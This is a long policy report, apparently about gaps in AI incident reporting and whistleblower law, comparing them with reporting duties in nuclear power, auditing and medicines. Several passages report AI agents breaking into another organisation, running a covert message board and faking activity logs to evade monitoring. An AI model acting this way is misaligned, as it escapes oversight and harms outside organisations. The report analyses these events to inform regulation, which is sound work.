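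The attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve eleven kinds of records, including complaints and recommendations about extra safeguards for testing. These should cover the emails in which two employees told executives that monitoring was inadequate. The attorneys general also demanded that OpenAI take no action against staff who reported harmful activities.

Their strongest demand was that OpenAI stop prompting its models to attempt advanced hacking in internal tests until it could show that the tests were safe. Many warnings to OpenAI made no such clear request, but the letter still lacked the force of a court order. The demand also had a drawback. OpenAI used hacking tests to discover how dangerous Astra was, so stopping them altogether would have left the company knowing less about its own model.

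California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced his own investigation. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that he later issued a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. Such an investigation could establish whether anyone told OpenAI's leaders about the message board, which METR had agreed not to examine. Members of Congress had also demanded records from OpenAI, but Mission Local reported in September that they had obtained little.

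### Proposals to change the law

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring companies to disclose hacks by their agents. OpenAI asked California on 21 August to strengthen SB 53, as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, including conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

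OpenAI's proposed definition would cover the break-in at Hugging Face, but it fits the signs that preceded the attack much less well. It would probably not cover the agents' message board on OpenAI's server, because the agents had defeated only OpenAI's own security. It is also unclear whether it would cover their use of a German wiki that anyone could edit.

OpenAI's motives attracted suspicion because it had opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. An expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules could protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. The proposal can be useful even if it also helps OpenAI, and Calvin welcomed the request because policymakers were still getting used to the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release.

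The request came in the last days of California's legislative session. In September, Newsom signed two other bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 creates a voluntary system in which approved organisations assess AI models, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reported that the state has until January 2028 to certify the assessors. These measures may improve the evidence about models, but they do not change SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident.

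Newsom's office defended SB 53 to Mission Local, saying it "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department isn't required to consider whether the definition of an incident is too narrow. An earlier version of the bill gave the attorney general some power to adjust the law by regulation, but lawmakers removed that power, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the final bill.

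Arnold and Llerena want regulators to be able to require reports of events that reveal something unexpected, such as advanced hacking ability or a serious security failure, even if nobody is harmed. They also want regulators to have the power to investigate, since officials won't learn from a short notice how AI agents escaped or whether staff had seen it happen before.

*Trust but Verify (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026)*, a report the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in November, also calls for California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It treats SB 53 as a first step and says that one of the main choices the state still has to make is how to triage incident reports. One of its writers has since joined Cal OES, so the agency may be receptive. Another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

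National rules could eventually replace this patchwork. SB 53 allows Cal OES to accept compliance with a federal reporting standard that is at least equivalent to the state's. In September, three senators from both parties were negotiating an AI safety bill, according to IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, but the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, told Mission Local that he did not regret opposing SB 1047 and still preferred federal regulation. Until Congress acts, a company can keep a model's harmless escape secret unless some other law applies.

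### Too many reports, too little secrecy and too much cost

Wider reporting could overwhelm the people who read the reports. Models cheat, probe their limits and trigger alarms all the time, and OpenAI's staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from its tests, according to people quoted in the attorneys general's letter. If companies sent every odd result to Cal OES, an official might overlook a serious one.

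This is a good argument against reporting every anomaly, but not against reporting actual escapes. At the August hearing, Kyla Guru of Anthropic said the company searched 141,000 test logs after OpenAI's announcement and found the first three break-ins by its own models (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Three reports would not have overwhelmed anyone. One report can also lead to the discovery of other incidents, as OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its logs.

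A rule that also covered failed attempts and unauthorised messages between agents would produce many more reports. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent events, and in some cases letting companies combine and anonymise them. Companies could still quickly notify officials of anything that might be ongoing. A monthly count of message boards would have been useful to Cal OES in June, but it would still have needed a phone call about the agents that were already reaching other systems.

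Companies also worry that reports could reveal trade secrets or teach attackers how to get past a safeguard. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, and officials must consider the risks before sharing the reports. The exemption makes a leak less likely, but other companies and the public may learn nothing. Cal OES's annual report will contain only combined, anonymous information, and because there are so few frontier developers, it may have to be very vague to avoid identifying them. Regulators could still warn other developers quickly about a flaw without naming the company that found it.

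The report California now requires takes little work to prepare, because it consists of four pieces of information. A detailed investigation would take far more work, and engineers who are trying to stop an attack shouldn't have to spend that day writing to a regulator. Arnold and Llerena propose accepting a simple notice first and requiring the full account after the company has contained the problem.

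Reporting requirements can also penalise the companies that look hardest for problems. A company that searches 141,000 logs will have more to disclose than one that searches none, and may look more dangerous as a result. Keeping reports confidential reduces the damage to its reputation, but a careless company will still have nothing to report unless the law also requires it to monitor its models, as OpenAI proposed in August.

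## Employees who took their warnings outside the company

Companies write their own system cards and are the first to judge which incidents they have to report. An employee who thinks the company's account misses the real danger may tell someone outside. In autumn 2026, a member of OpenAI's safety team and a researcher at Anthropic resigned and publicly explained why, and OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over their handling of confidential information.

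### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches. He worked there for three and a half years, and his reports covered 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). On 3 October he announced his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic.

Robinson isn't a programmer. His team explained to the public what each model did, how it worked and what dangers it might pose. Josh Marshall writes in *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (Talking Points Memo) that Robinson joined OpenAI in 2023 sceptical of both the grandest hopes and the worst fears for AI, and now can't be sure the fears are wrong. Marshall found this more persuasive than the same view from a lifelong believer, though he wondered whether Robinson had absorbed some of OpenAI's assumptions during his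 three years there.

Robinson's main complaint is about iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, looking for problems and improving its safeguards in response. This approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", he wrote in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), and the failures get bigger as the systems become more capable. OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, but it couldn't undo the break-in at Hugging Face, which Robinson used as an example. He asked readers to imagine agents that behave like ransomware gangs, never sleep and lock up hospitals' computer systems.

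David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety lead, called the culture broken because he didn't think the trouble came from a missing rule or bad people. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him describing his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, but part of a company that "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. Business Insider reported that he also saw a clear gap between what OpenAI said about risk and what it did. He again called the culture broken in an interview for *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026).

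Robinson was worried about how quickly one launch followed another, a concern that doesn't fit easily into a launch report. Outsiders can learn from such a report what the testers found in one model, and critics can use it to hold the company to its promises, as the Midas Project did when it noticed the missing risk tiers. But twelve accurate reports could each describe an acceptable risk while the company left itself less and less time to find the next problem.

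### What he would borrow from nuclear plants

Robinson wants AI companies to copy the layers of backup and the slow, careful planning of nuclear power plants, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote. He also pointed to busy airports and called for a new science of controlling autonomous agents. Marshall reports that Robinson thinks government regulation is necessary, though The News International reports that he doesn't think new laws alone would be enough.

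After the alert on 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised letting the test continue. If a second team had been required to review that advice and had its own power to stop the test, it might have corrected the mistake.

Backup checks work best when they fail for different reasons. Suppose two checks each miss one dangerous result in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. If both rely on the model's written reasoning, and the model leaves its plans out, they could both miss the same one in ten. Nuclear engineers know about this problem, but AI models, unlike reactors, can falsify the evidence used to check them. METR found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs, so an AI company may have to copy the principle from nuclear engineering and invent most of the methods.

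### OpenAI's reply

An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. The spokesperson also said the company was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage.

Some evidence supported this. OpenAI had paused training in September, delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, and notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agents. The pause fits Robinson's description of trial and error, because it came after agents had misbehaved. The Astra delay is better evidence for OpenAI, because the company acted before release. It shows that safety staff could still affect a launch, though one delay doesn't refute a claim about culture.

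### Why the warning appeared in a magazine

Robinson had spent years writing OpenAI's official account of its risks, but he published his essay in The Atlantic, probably because his complaint concerned the people who set the company's pace. A tester who finds a dangerous behaviour can ask an executive to delay one release, but Robinson wanted the company to work differently and governments to regulate it. Reuters took the headline of *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) from his essay. A line like that could reach voters and legislators, who would never see an internal memo.

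It is unclear from news coverage whether he first made the same case to OpenAI's chief executive or board. If he did and they rejected it, the essay was a last resort. If he didn't, OpenAI's leaders learned from a magazine what the man who wrote their safety reports thought of them. That would also be a failure, though it would be hard to say who was responsible.

The essay also can't show how many of Robinson's colleagues agreed with him, or that a slower OpenAI would have prevented the break-in. The break-in was already public, so Robinson was interpreting known events as someone who had watched the company closely. Measured against the four tests of an explicit warning, the essay names no recipient and sets no deadline. Robinson did say roughly what he wanted companies to do, which most system cards don't.

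Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) described the departing employee as joining "a growing chorus" of employees raising alarms. The others in the news that autumn had different reasons, and three of them had not chosen to leave.

### Jacob Coxon's forecast

The Wall Street Journal reported on 8 September that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, was leaving the industry. He feared that companies were racing to build self-improving systems that nobody could control. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes his estimate that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already."

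According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The newsletter also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk.

Hubinger's two judgements help explain how Anthropic could rate the risk as "low" in the same month that one of its researchers left in fear. The rating covered models the company already had, while Coxon was worried about the ones it would build next. Unlike Robinson, Coxon gave a date, but he said only what "could" happen, so his forecast is almost impossible to disprove. Their arguments also differed, because Robinson described how one company worked, and someone could agree with him while thinking human extinction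 very unlikely.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

OpenAI confirmed on 1 October that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken its rules for handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). According to Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026), The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation. All three had often posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, 2026).

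The researchers replied in a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and a third body, the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a separate explanation for each of them:

| Researcher | Relevant work | Their account |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation | He tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing, and the investigation needed close contact with outsiders |
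| Balesni | Agreements between companies to keep models' reasoning readable | He consulted board members, executives and his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing material |
| Wang | Recruiting, for which she had access to an executive's email | She had asked for the access to end, opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

According to this account, Wang's dismissal was unrelated to an outside group. The three also denied being the source of a news article about new model designs that would be harder to monitor, and said the article had undermined their work.

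OpenAI defended firing the three researchers, calling their conduct a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026).

Both sides could be partly right. A company has to protect secrets, especially those that would help someone steal or misuse a model, and a researcher can break a written rule while doing what colleagues have done for years. An outsider would need to see the messages and the rules in force that summer to settle the dispute.

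By their own account, these three were doing their jobs when they dealt with outsiders, so they were not whistleblowers in the usual sense. Their letter is a better example of a warning than Robinson's essay. They addressed it to bodies with oversight of safety and asked OpenAI to keep its promise of employee-like access for outside evaluators, to stop making models harder to monitor, and to clarify how staff may work with external safety organisations. They warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. They have an interest in that claim, but people who see a colleague dismissed for talking to outsiders, under rules they don't understand, will probably talk to outsiders less.

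OpenAI seems to have continued with at least part of the first request. In *AI #195* on 19 November, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) mentioned the company's "new somewhat embedded evaluators".

### The claim to a right to warn

AI employees had been asking for clearer protection since June 2024, when 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws deal mainly with illegal conduct, whereas many of the dangers they saw were not yet regulated. They wanted companies to make four promises:

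1. Not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish critics by taking away money they had already earned.
2. To set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. To let staff discuss risks openly, including in public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

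The first promise responded to OpenAI's practice of asking departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing their vested shares. OpenAI abandoned the practice after journalists exposed it in May 2024. That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the letter, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research about the risks of highly capable AI, and of the growing influence of the company's communications and lobbying teams over what staff could publish.

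California turned part of the letter into law. Since January 2026, SB 53 has protected employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers of frontier models can't punish these employees for a protected disclosure or use a contract to prevent one. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.

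The second ground applies even if the company isn't doing anything illegal, which addresses the letter's main objection to older laws. But the law covers fewer people and recipients than the letter's signatories wanted. It's unclear whether the law would have covered Robinson while he was at OpenAI, because a court would have to decide whether someone who writes about risks is responsible for addressing them.

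Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025, but Congress had not passed it by the end of that year. The bill would protect contractors and former employees as well as current staff. It would cover reports to regulators or Congress about a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, even if the danger fell below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe.

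### An employee who thinks a lawful release is dangerous

As an invented example, an evaluator at a large Californian company finds that a new model gives useful help with a biological weapon. Her managers disagree with her reading of the tests. The company has followed its framework, prepared its system card and met every legal requirement, and it plans to release the model next week. Whether SB 53 protects her depends on whom she tells:

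| Recipient | Protected by SB 53's whistleblower rules? |
|---|---|
| The attorney general or a federal authority | Yes |
| Her manager, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem | Yes |
| Cal OES, which receives the company's incident reports | No, because these rules don't list it as a recipient |
| METR, a rival company or a magazine | No |

Her tests give her reasonable cause for concern, and a biological weapon could kill more than 50 people, the threshold in SB 53. Many other employees would have a weaker case. A salesman who saw the same results isn't a covered employee. California's general whistleblower law might protect him if he reported a suspected crime or breach of regulations, but this release is lawful. A tester who expected the model to worsen the mental health of thousands of users would also have a weaker case, because SB 53 counts only the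 deaths, injuries or damage from a single incident. Coxon's fear about the direction of the whole industry might not be specific enough.

If the company fires the evaluator anyway, she can sue. Once she shows that her disclosure contributed to the dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her for other reasons. This protection is strong, but she would be using it months after the release.

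Telling the attorney general might not stop the release either, because the company hasn't broken SB 53. He could pass her report to the governor or the federal government, who might pressure the company. But even if she fully exercised her right to warn, he might be unable to do anything by next week.

### Permission to warn and a duty to warn

SB 53 prohibits the evaluator's employer from punishing her for giving a warning, but it doesn't require her to give one. If she and 20 colleagues all see the dangerous result and say nothing, none of them has broken the law.

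When employees are only permitted to report risks, the attorney general can't tell whether an absence of reports means that the company is safe or that its employees are afraid to speak up. Giving one named person a duty to report would let the attorney general ask that person what she knew and why she hadn't reported it.

The law requires large companies to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the concerns with officers and directors at least once a quarter. That would get a complaint to the board without relying on a sympathetic manager. But quarterly reporting could be too slow, since OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing its concerns about the model. The process also depends on an employee deciding to use the channel.

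### Relying on conscience

The best reason to rely on individuals is that they can notice dangers that no rule covers. Two OpenAI employees correctly warned executives by email about poor monitoring, though no capability threshold required them to. Someone without official responsibility can also act when the person who has it is hiding the problem. A duty to warn should therefore supplement whistleblower protection rather than replace it.

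Giving up a well-paid job is also good evidence that a person means what they say. When Robinson resigned, Matias (2026), who knows him, wrote that people should take notice when he decides a problem is "too endemic to solve from the inside". But a resignation is much weaker evidence that the person is right, because insiders with similar knowledge disagree widely. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic with an estimate above 10%, while Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, has put the chance of extinction from smarter-than-human AI at around 50%. Whether and when insiders speak up may depend on their temperament and savings as much as on the danger.

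Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, endorsed the 2024 letter, whose signatories wanted to make it safer to speak up from inside. On 8 October he went further and published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. There is a good case for leaving. Safety staff make a company's models more useful and its assurances more believable, so by staying they may help it develop AI faster. A former employee can also advise a government or an external evaluator without asking the company's permission.

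How much resignations weaken internal warnings depends on who resigns. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that ten people at a company know about a danger. Three of them each have a 30% chance of warning the chief executive, and the other seven each have a 1% chance. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks is about 68%. If the first three resign, it falls to about 7%, although most of the team remains. An appeal for employees who prioritise safety to leave is likely to remove those three.

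Employees can raise concerns without leaving the company. The dismissed researchers wrote that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, and the delay to GPT-6.1 Astra began with researchers' concerns. Bengio's advice makes most sense for someone who has clearly warned a person able to act and been refused, and much less for a researcher whose objection can still hold back a launch. In mid-November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with a new system card, and someone other than Robinson had to decide how to describe its risks.

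## Laws in other industries that make a named person report danger

California protects some AI employees who warn the authorities, but it doesn't require any of them to. Stricter rules in nuclear power, company auditing and medicines require a particular person or firm to look out for danger or report it. The best evidence on how these duties work comes from nuclear power, and much of it is discouraging.

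### Nuclear directors and officers

In 1974, Congress required directors and responsible officers of firms that build, own, run or supply parts for nuclear facilities to report safety hazards. Under the U.S. Code's *Compliance with safety regulations* (2022), they must immediately notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) if they obtain information "reasonably indicating" either a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard or a breach of the safety rules that relates to such a hazard. They are exempt only if they actually know that somebody has already told the NRC.

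The NRC's detailed rules, 10 CFR Part 21 (*Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance*), define a responsible officer as the president, a vice-president or anyone else with executive authority over the work. They define a substantial safety hazard as a loss of safety function that greatly reduces the public's protection. An engineer who finds a cracked valve has no personal duty to call the NRC, but the firm must have a procedure for evaluating the crack and telling someone who does have that duty.

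The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification of failure to comply or existence of a defect* sets these deadlines:

| Who acts | What they must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | Evaluate the problem, or send the NRC an interim report | 60 days after discovery |
| The firm | Tell a director or responsible officer about a defect | 5 working days after the evaluation |
| The director or officer | Notify the NRC by fax or telephone | 2 days after receiving the information |
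| The director or officer | Send a written report | 30 days after receiving the information |

About 69 days can therefore pass between discovery and the first call, although the statute requires notification "immediately". The count also starts late, because "discovery" means finishing the document that first identifies the problem. A supplier that can't evaluate a fault itself has five working days to tell the plants that bought the part.

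The written report must describe the hazard, name whoever is responsible for fixing it, and state how long the repair will take. It must also give the name and address of the person informing the NRC. The rule doesn't require an estimate of how likely an accident is. An officer can have a colleague make the report but remains responsible for it.

An officer who "knowingly and consciously" fails to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) of a defect faces a civil penalty. The NRC's *Adjustment of Civil Penalties for Inflation for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) keeps the maximum at $372,240 per violation per day, so failing to report for a month could in theory lead to penalties of about $11 million. Wilful violations can also be crimes. The firm must tell an officer about a defect within five working days, which is important because an officer who never learns of a defect hasn't knowingly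 failed to report it.

A vice-president who has information that reasonably indicates a valve is defective must notify the NRC even if the chief executive disagrees, because Part 21 has no exception for a superior's orders. An engineer is in a weaker position, since the firm's evaluation may find no defect and never reach an officer. The engineer can telephone the NRC voluntarily, and the agency will withhold the caller's name where the law allows. Section 211 of the same Act bans retaliation against nuclear workers who raise safety concerns.

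### Defects that plants did not report

In 1991 the NRC tried to cut duplicate paperwork by letting operating plants meet their Part 21 duty through its separate rules for reporting events. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Implementation of 10 CFR Part 21* (2011) explained why this caused trouble. Part 21 covers a defect that could cause the loss of a safety function, but the auditors read the event rules as covering only an actual loss. If a badly made part disables one of two pumps, the other can still perform the safety function, so the plant may have no event to report. NASA's managers were similarly reassured by a second O-ring before Challenger's last flight.

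The other plants that bought the same pump then don't hear about the defect. Their pumps could fail too, and a plant could lose both its pumps at once if both contain the bad part.

The auditors found that companies running at least 28% of US reactors did not, as standard practice, report a defect unless the event rules also required it. Four of the seven senior NRC inspectors they interviewed described companies that did no further evaluation once they found no reportable event. Judging by the control-room logs of three reactors, several more safety components failed without meeting the event threshold for every failed one that plants reported.

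NRC staff had separately found 24 event reports over ten months that described apparent Part 21 defects the plants had not reported as such. The staff agreed with only five of the 11 cases on the auditors' own list. The NRC had not imposed a civil penalty on a plant operator for this kind of lapse in at least eight years. That record covers only companies, so it doesn't show whether any individual officer has paid a fine.

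Many of the companies were following the rule as they understood it. The NRC had written in 1991 that if an event was not reportable, the evaluation itself met the plant's obligations under Part 21. Some of the agency's own inspectors read the rule the same way.

The problem persisted eleven years later. In the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Special Inquiry into Counterfeit, Fraudulent, and Suspect Items* (2022), an NRC official described a case in which the shaft of an emergency water pump snapped soon after a plant installed it. The plant's operator confirmed that the shaft was counterfeit but did not tell the NRC, because its compliance manager thought Part 21 applied only to parts not yet in service. The event rules would have required a report only if both pumps had failed.

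NRC specialists told the official that they shared his concern but couldn't act on it, and that he should drop the violation. This is one unnamed person's account, though it fits what the auditors found in 2011.

The auditors had recommended rewriting Part 21, and the NRC started to do so but abandoned the work in 2016 to save money. Ordaz (2017), in *Status of Recommendations*, told the inspector general's office that the NRC planned to endorse guidance written by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. In March 2026 the NRC amended the clause that lets plants rely on event reporting, but only to extend it to a new type of reactor licence, and the clause was still in Part 21 that June.

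### What the number of nuclear reports can show

Part 21 reports from operating plants fell by at least half between 2011 and the 2022 inquiry. In 2019 the NRC's *Final Supporting Statement for 10 CFR Part 21* forecast 88 reports a year from all types of firms, down from an earlier estimate of 178. The NRC attributed the drop to plant closures and the near completion of new reactors. This probably explains part of it, because building a reactor involves buying many new parts.

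But a fall in reports could mean fewer defects or less reporting, and the totals alone don't show which. A source at one company told the 2022 investigators that the company received parts that met the criteria for Part 21 screening two or three times a year. The investigators found no Part 21 reports from that company in the NRC's records. Screening can clear a part, so the absence of reports doesn't prove a violation, but it would have been a good reason for an inspection.

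Over-reporting doesn't appear to be a problem. The rule covers about 2,000 organisations, so 88 reports is less than one for every 20. The NRC expected to spend 49 staff hours on each issue. It estimated that complying takes the industry about 32,000 hours a year, nearly four-fifths of it spent keeping records.

The NRC, judging its own programme, says the reports it does receive are useful, and it has based many of its safety notices to other plants on them. Neither inspector general's report estimated how many accidents the duty had prevented, which would be very hard to do.

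### The auditor's route past the board

Companies listed on US stock exchanges pay an outside accounting firm to audit their accounts. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act requires that firm to act if it comes across signs of a crime or other illegal act. The duty belongs to the firm rather than to one employee, though a particular partner leads each audit. The U.S. Code's *Audit requirements* and the rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 1997 create this sequence:

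1. The auditor finds signs of an illegal act. It works out whether one is likely to have occurred and how it might affect the accounts.
2. Unless the act is clearly trivial, the auditor tells the appropriate level of management as soon as practicable. It also makes sure that the board's audit committee knows enough about it.
3. The auditor reports its conclusions directly to the full board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, neither senior management nor the board has ensured a timely and appropriate remedy, and this failure is likely to make the auditor resign or depart from its standard audit report.
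4. The board has one business day to notify the SEC, and must give the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If the copy doesn't arrive in time, the auditor sends its own report to the SEC by the end of the next business day.

A board that receives the report on a Monday therefore has until Tuesday to notify the SEC. If it doesn't, the auditor has until Wednesday to do so. The auditor may resign at that point, but it must still send the SEC the report (Journal of Accountancy, 1997).

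If the auditor has reported to the board and hasn't received a copy of the company's notice to the SEC, it can go to the SEC itself. It doesn't need anyone's permission or proof that the directors acted in bad faith. The board can dispute the auditor's conclusions, but it can't keep them from the SEC by staying silent.

The earlier steps leave much more room for argument. For example, an auditor might discover that a construction company bribed officials to win a fifth of its contracts, and management might promise a six-month internal inquiry. If the auditor accepts this as a timely and appropriate remedy, the process stops at the second step and the SEC gets no report. If it doesn't, the auditor has to confront managers it deals with every week and may lose the client.

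FindLaw's *Greater Use of SEC Enforcement Tool Against Accounting Firms* says that an accounting firm can't be held liable in a private lawsuit for making the report to the SEC, but may face civil penalties for failing to make it. The immunity doesn't stop the company from hiring a different auditor the next year. The article also says that a federal district court had set a low threshold for triggering the duty, which should make it harder for a firm to justify not reporting because it had doubts.

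### Why few auditor reports reach the SEC

There is little evidence on whether Section 10A works. PolicyRisk's *SEC Reinstates Rule for Reporting Ignored Corporate Illegalities*, a summary of a 2025 SEC notice, describes the reports as rare. It says the SEC estimates the extra reporting burden at 5 hours a year for all companies combined, which would cover only a handful of reports.

Reports may be rare because the law works. Directors who know that the auditor must go to the SEC have a strong reason to deal with an illegal act before the third step, so no report is needed. But reports would also be rare if auditors persuaded themselves that weak remedies were good enough. Counting the reports filed can't distinguish these explanations, so researchers would have to check what auditors had known about frauds that came to light later.

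According to FindLaw, the SEC was making greater use of Section 10A against accounting firms. This suggests the agency thought some firms had failed to make required reports, though this evidence doesn't show how many others did the same.

### The qualified person for medicines

European Union medicines law gives one person a continuing job instead of a duty that begins when something goes wrong. Under Article 104 of Directive 2001/83/EC, a company that sells a medicine must "permanently and continuously" have a qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance, the work of detecting and assessing side effects. That person must live and work in the EU and is responsible for setting up and maintaining the company's safety monitoring system.

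Commission Implementing Regulation 520/2012 requires the company to give the qualified person enough authority to influence its drug safety monitoring system and how well that system performs. Under the European Medicines Agency's guidance on good practice, the qualified person should be able to see any information they consider relevant, including emerging safety concerns and clinical trial results. Regulators should also be able to reach them 24 hours a day, and a deputy should cover their absences.

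The company must report suspected harm from a medicine even without proof that the medicine caused it. It must send reports of serious suspected reactions to the EU's database within 15 days, and reports of non-serious ones within 90 days. Under the guidance, it has three working days to alert the agency and national regulators to a new problem that may need urgent action.

The company holds these reporting duties, so the qualified person runs the system but isn't solely responsible for it. EU fines also apply to the company, and national law determines whether the qualified person can be penalized. The pharmacovigilance rules don't give the qualified person special protection from dismissal, but the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers people who report breaches of medicines law.

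The rules are weakest when a superior disagrees with the qualified person, who has authority to "influence" the system but not to overrule the chief executive. The dispute doesn't automatically go to a regulator, as it does when an audited company's board stays silent. However, regulators already know the qualified person's name and can call them with questions, and a manager who wants to hide a problem has to consider that they might.

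There is little evidence on the role itself, because every company that sells medicines in the EU must have a qualified person and researchers can't compare companies with and without one. The best-known failure involved the Swiss company Roche. In 2012 the European Medicines Agency disclosed that British inspectors had found about 80,000 reports from a Roche support programme for American patients that the company had not assessed for possible side effects. More than 15,000 of the reports concerned patients who had died, though their illnesses may have caused the deaths.

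The agency later concluded that the lapses had not changed the balance of benefits and risks for Roche's medicines. Even so, a company with a legally required safety officer had left a huge number of reports unexamined. The officer's access to "relevant" information doesn't help much if another part of the company collects it and nobody realises it is relevant.

### What the duties depend on

A nuclear officer can report a defect because the industry defines the term fairly precisely. Part 21 starts from a "deviation", a departure from the technical requirements in the contract or approved design. An engineer can measure a pump shaft, compare it with its specification and show the officer the difference. The definition did not prevent the dispute over parts already in service, but both sides agreed that the shaft was counterfeit.

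No specification defines an honest company, so auditors rely on professional standards. The U.S. Code requires each audit to include procedures that give reasonable assurance of detecting illegal acts with a direct and material effect on the accounts. It refers to generally accepted auditing standards, which the SEC can modify. The test for when an auditor must report to the board also depends on competent auditors knowing what would make them depart from a standard report. Without that shared training, an auditor and a board would have only their own opinions to rely on in a dispute.

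The medicines system depends more on people outside the company. A single report of a heart attack rarely shows that a drug caused it, so regulators need a database large enough to reveal a pattern and staff who can interpret it. They also need inspectors, because an inspection uncovered the reports at Roche.

A capable regulator matters just as much in the nuclear industry, where a heavy penalty had little effect while, under the NRC's own guidance, companies did not have to report. In July 2026 the agency proposed optional quality rules for new reactors that would let it remove some oversight of suppliers, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The proposal would not rewrite Part 21, so suppliers' directors and officers would still have to report defects. But with fewer inspections, the NRC would be less likely to discover that one of them had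 failed to report a defect.

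## Which role at an AI company should hold the duty to warn

Rules set out when an officer of a nuclear supplier must telephone the regulator. No comparable rule applies to a named person at an AI company, so an employee who finds a danger has to rely on the company's own safety framework. Companies use these frameworks to settle who approves a release, but write much less in them about who must warn that person of a danger.

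### Who has to tell whom now

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines twelve of these documents. The entries below for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe the 2025 versions, and those for Anthropic and OpenAI come from the companies' own policies.

| Company | Who tells whom | Must anyone give a warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust what they have decided | Only about a confirmed breach of the policy that involves a material safety risk |
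| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group advises the chief executive or his delegate | No, the group gives a recommendation with reasons |
| Google DeepMind | Staff answer to an "appropriate governance function" | No, though Google aims to tell governments about some serious risks |
| Meta | Reviewers inform a leadership team, which decides on the release | No, they give an assessment |
| xAI | The company "may" notify law enforcement | No |

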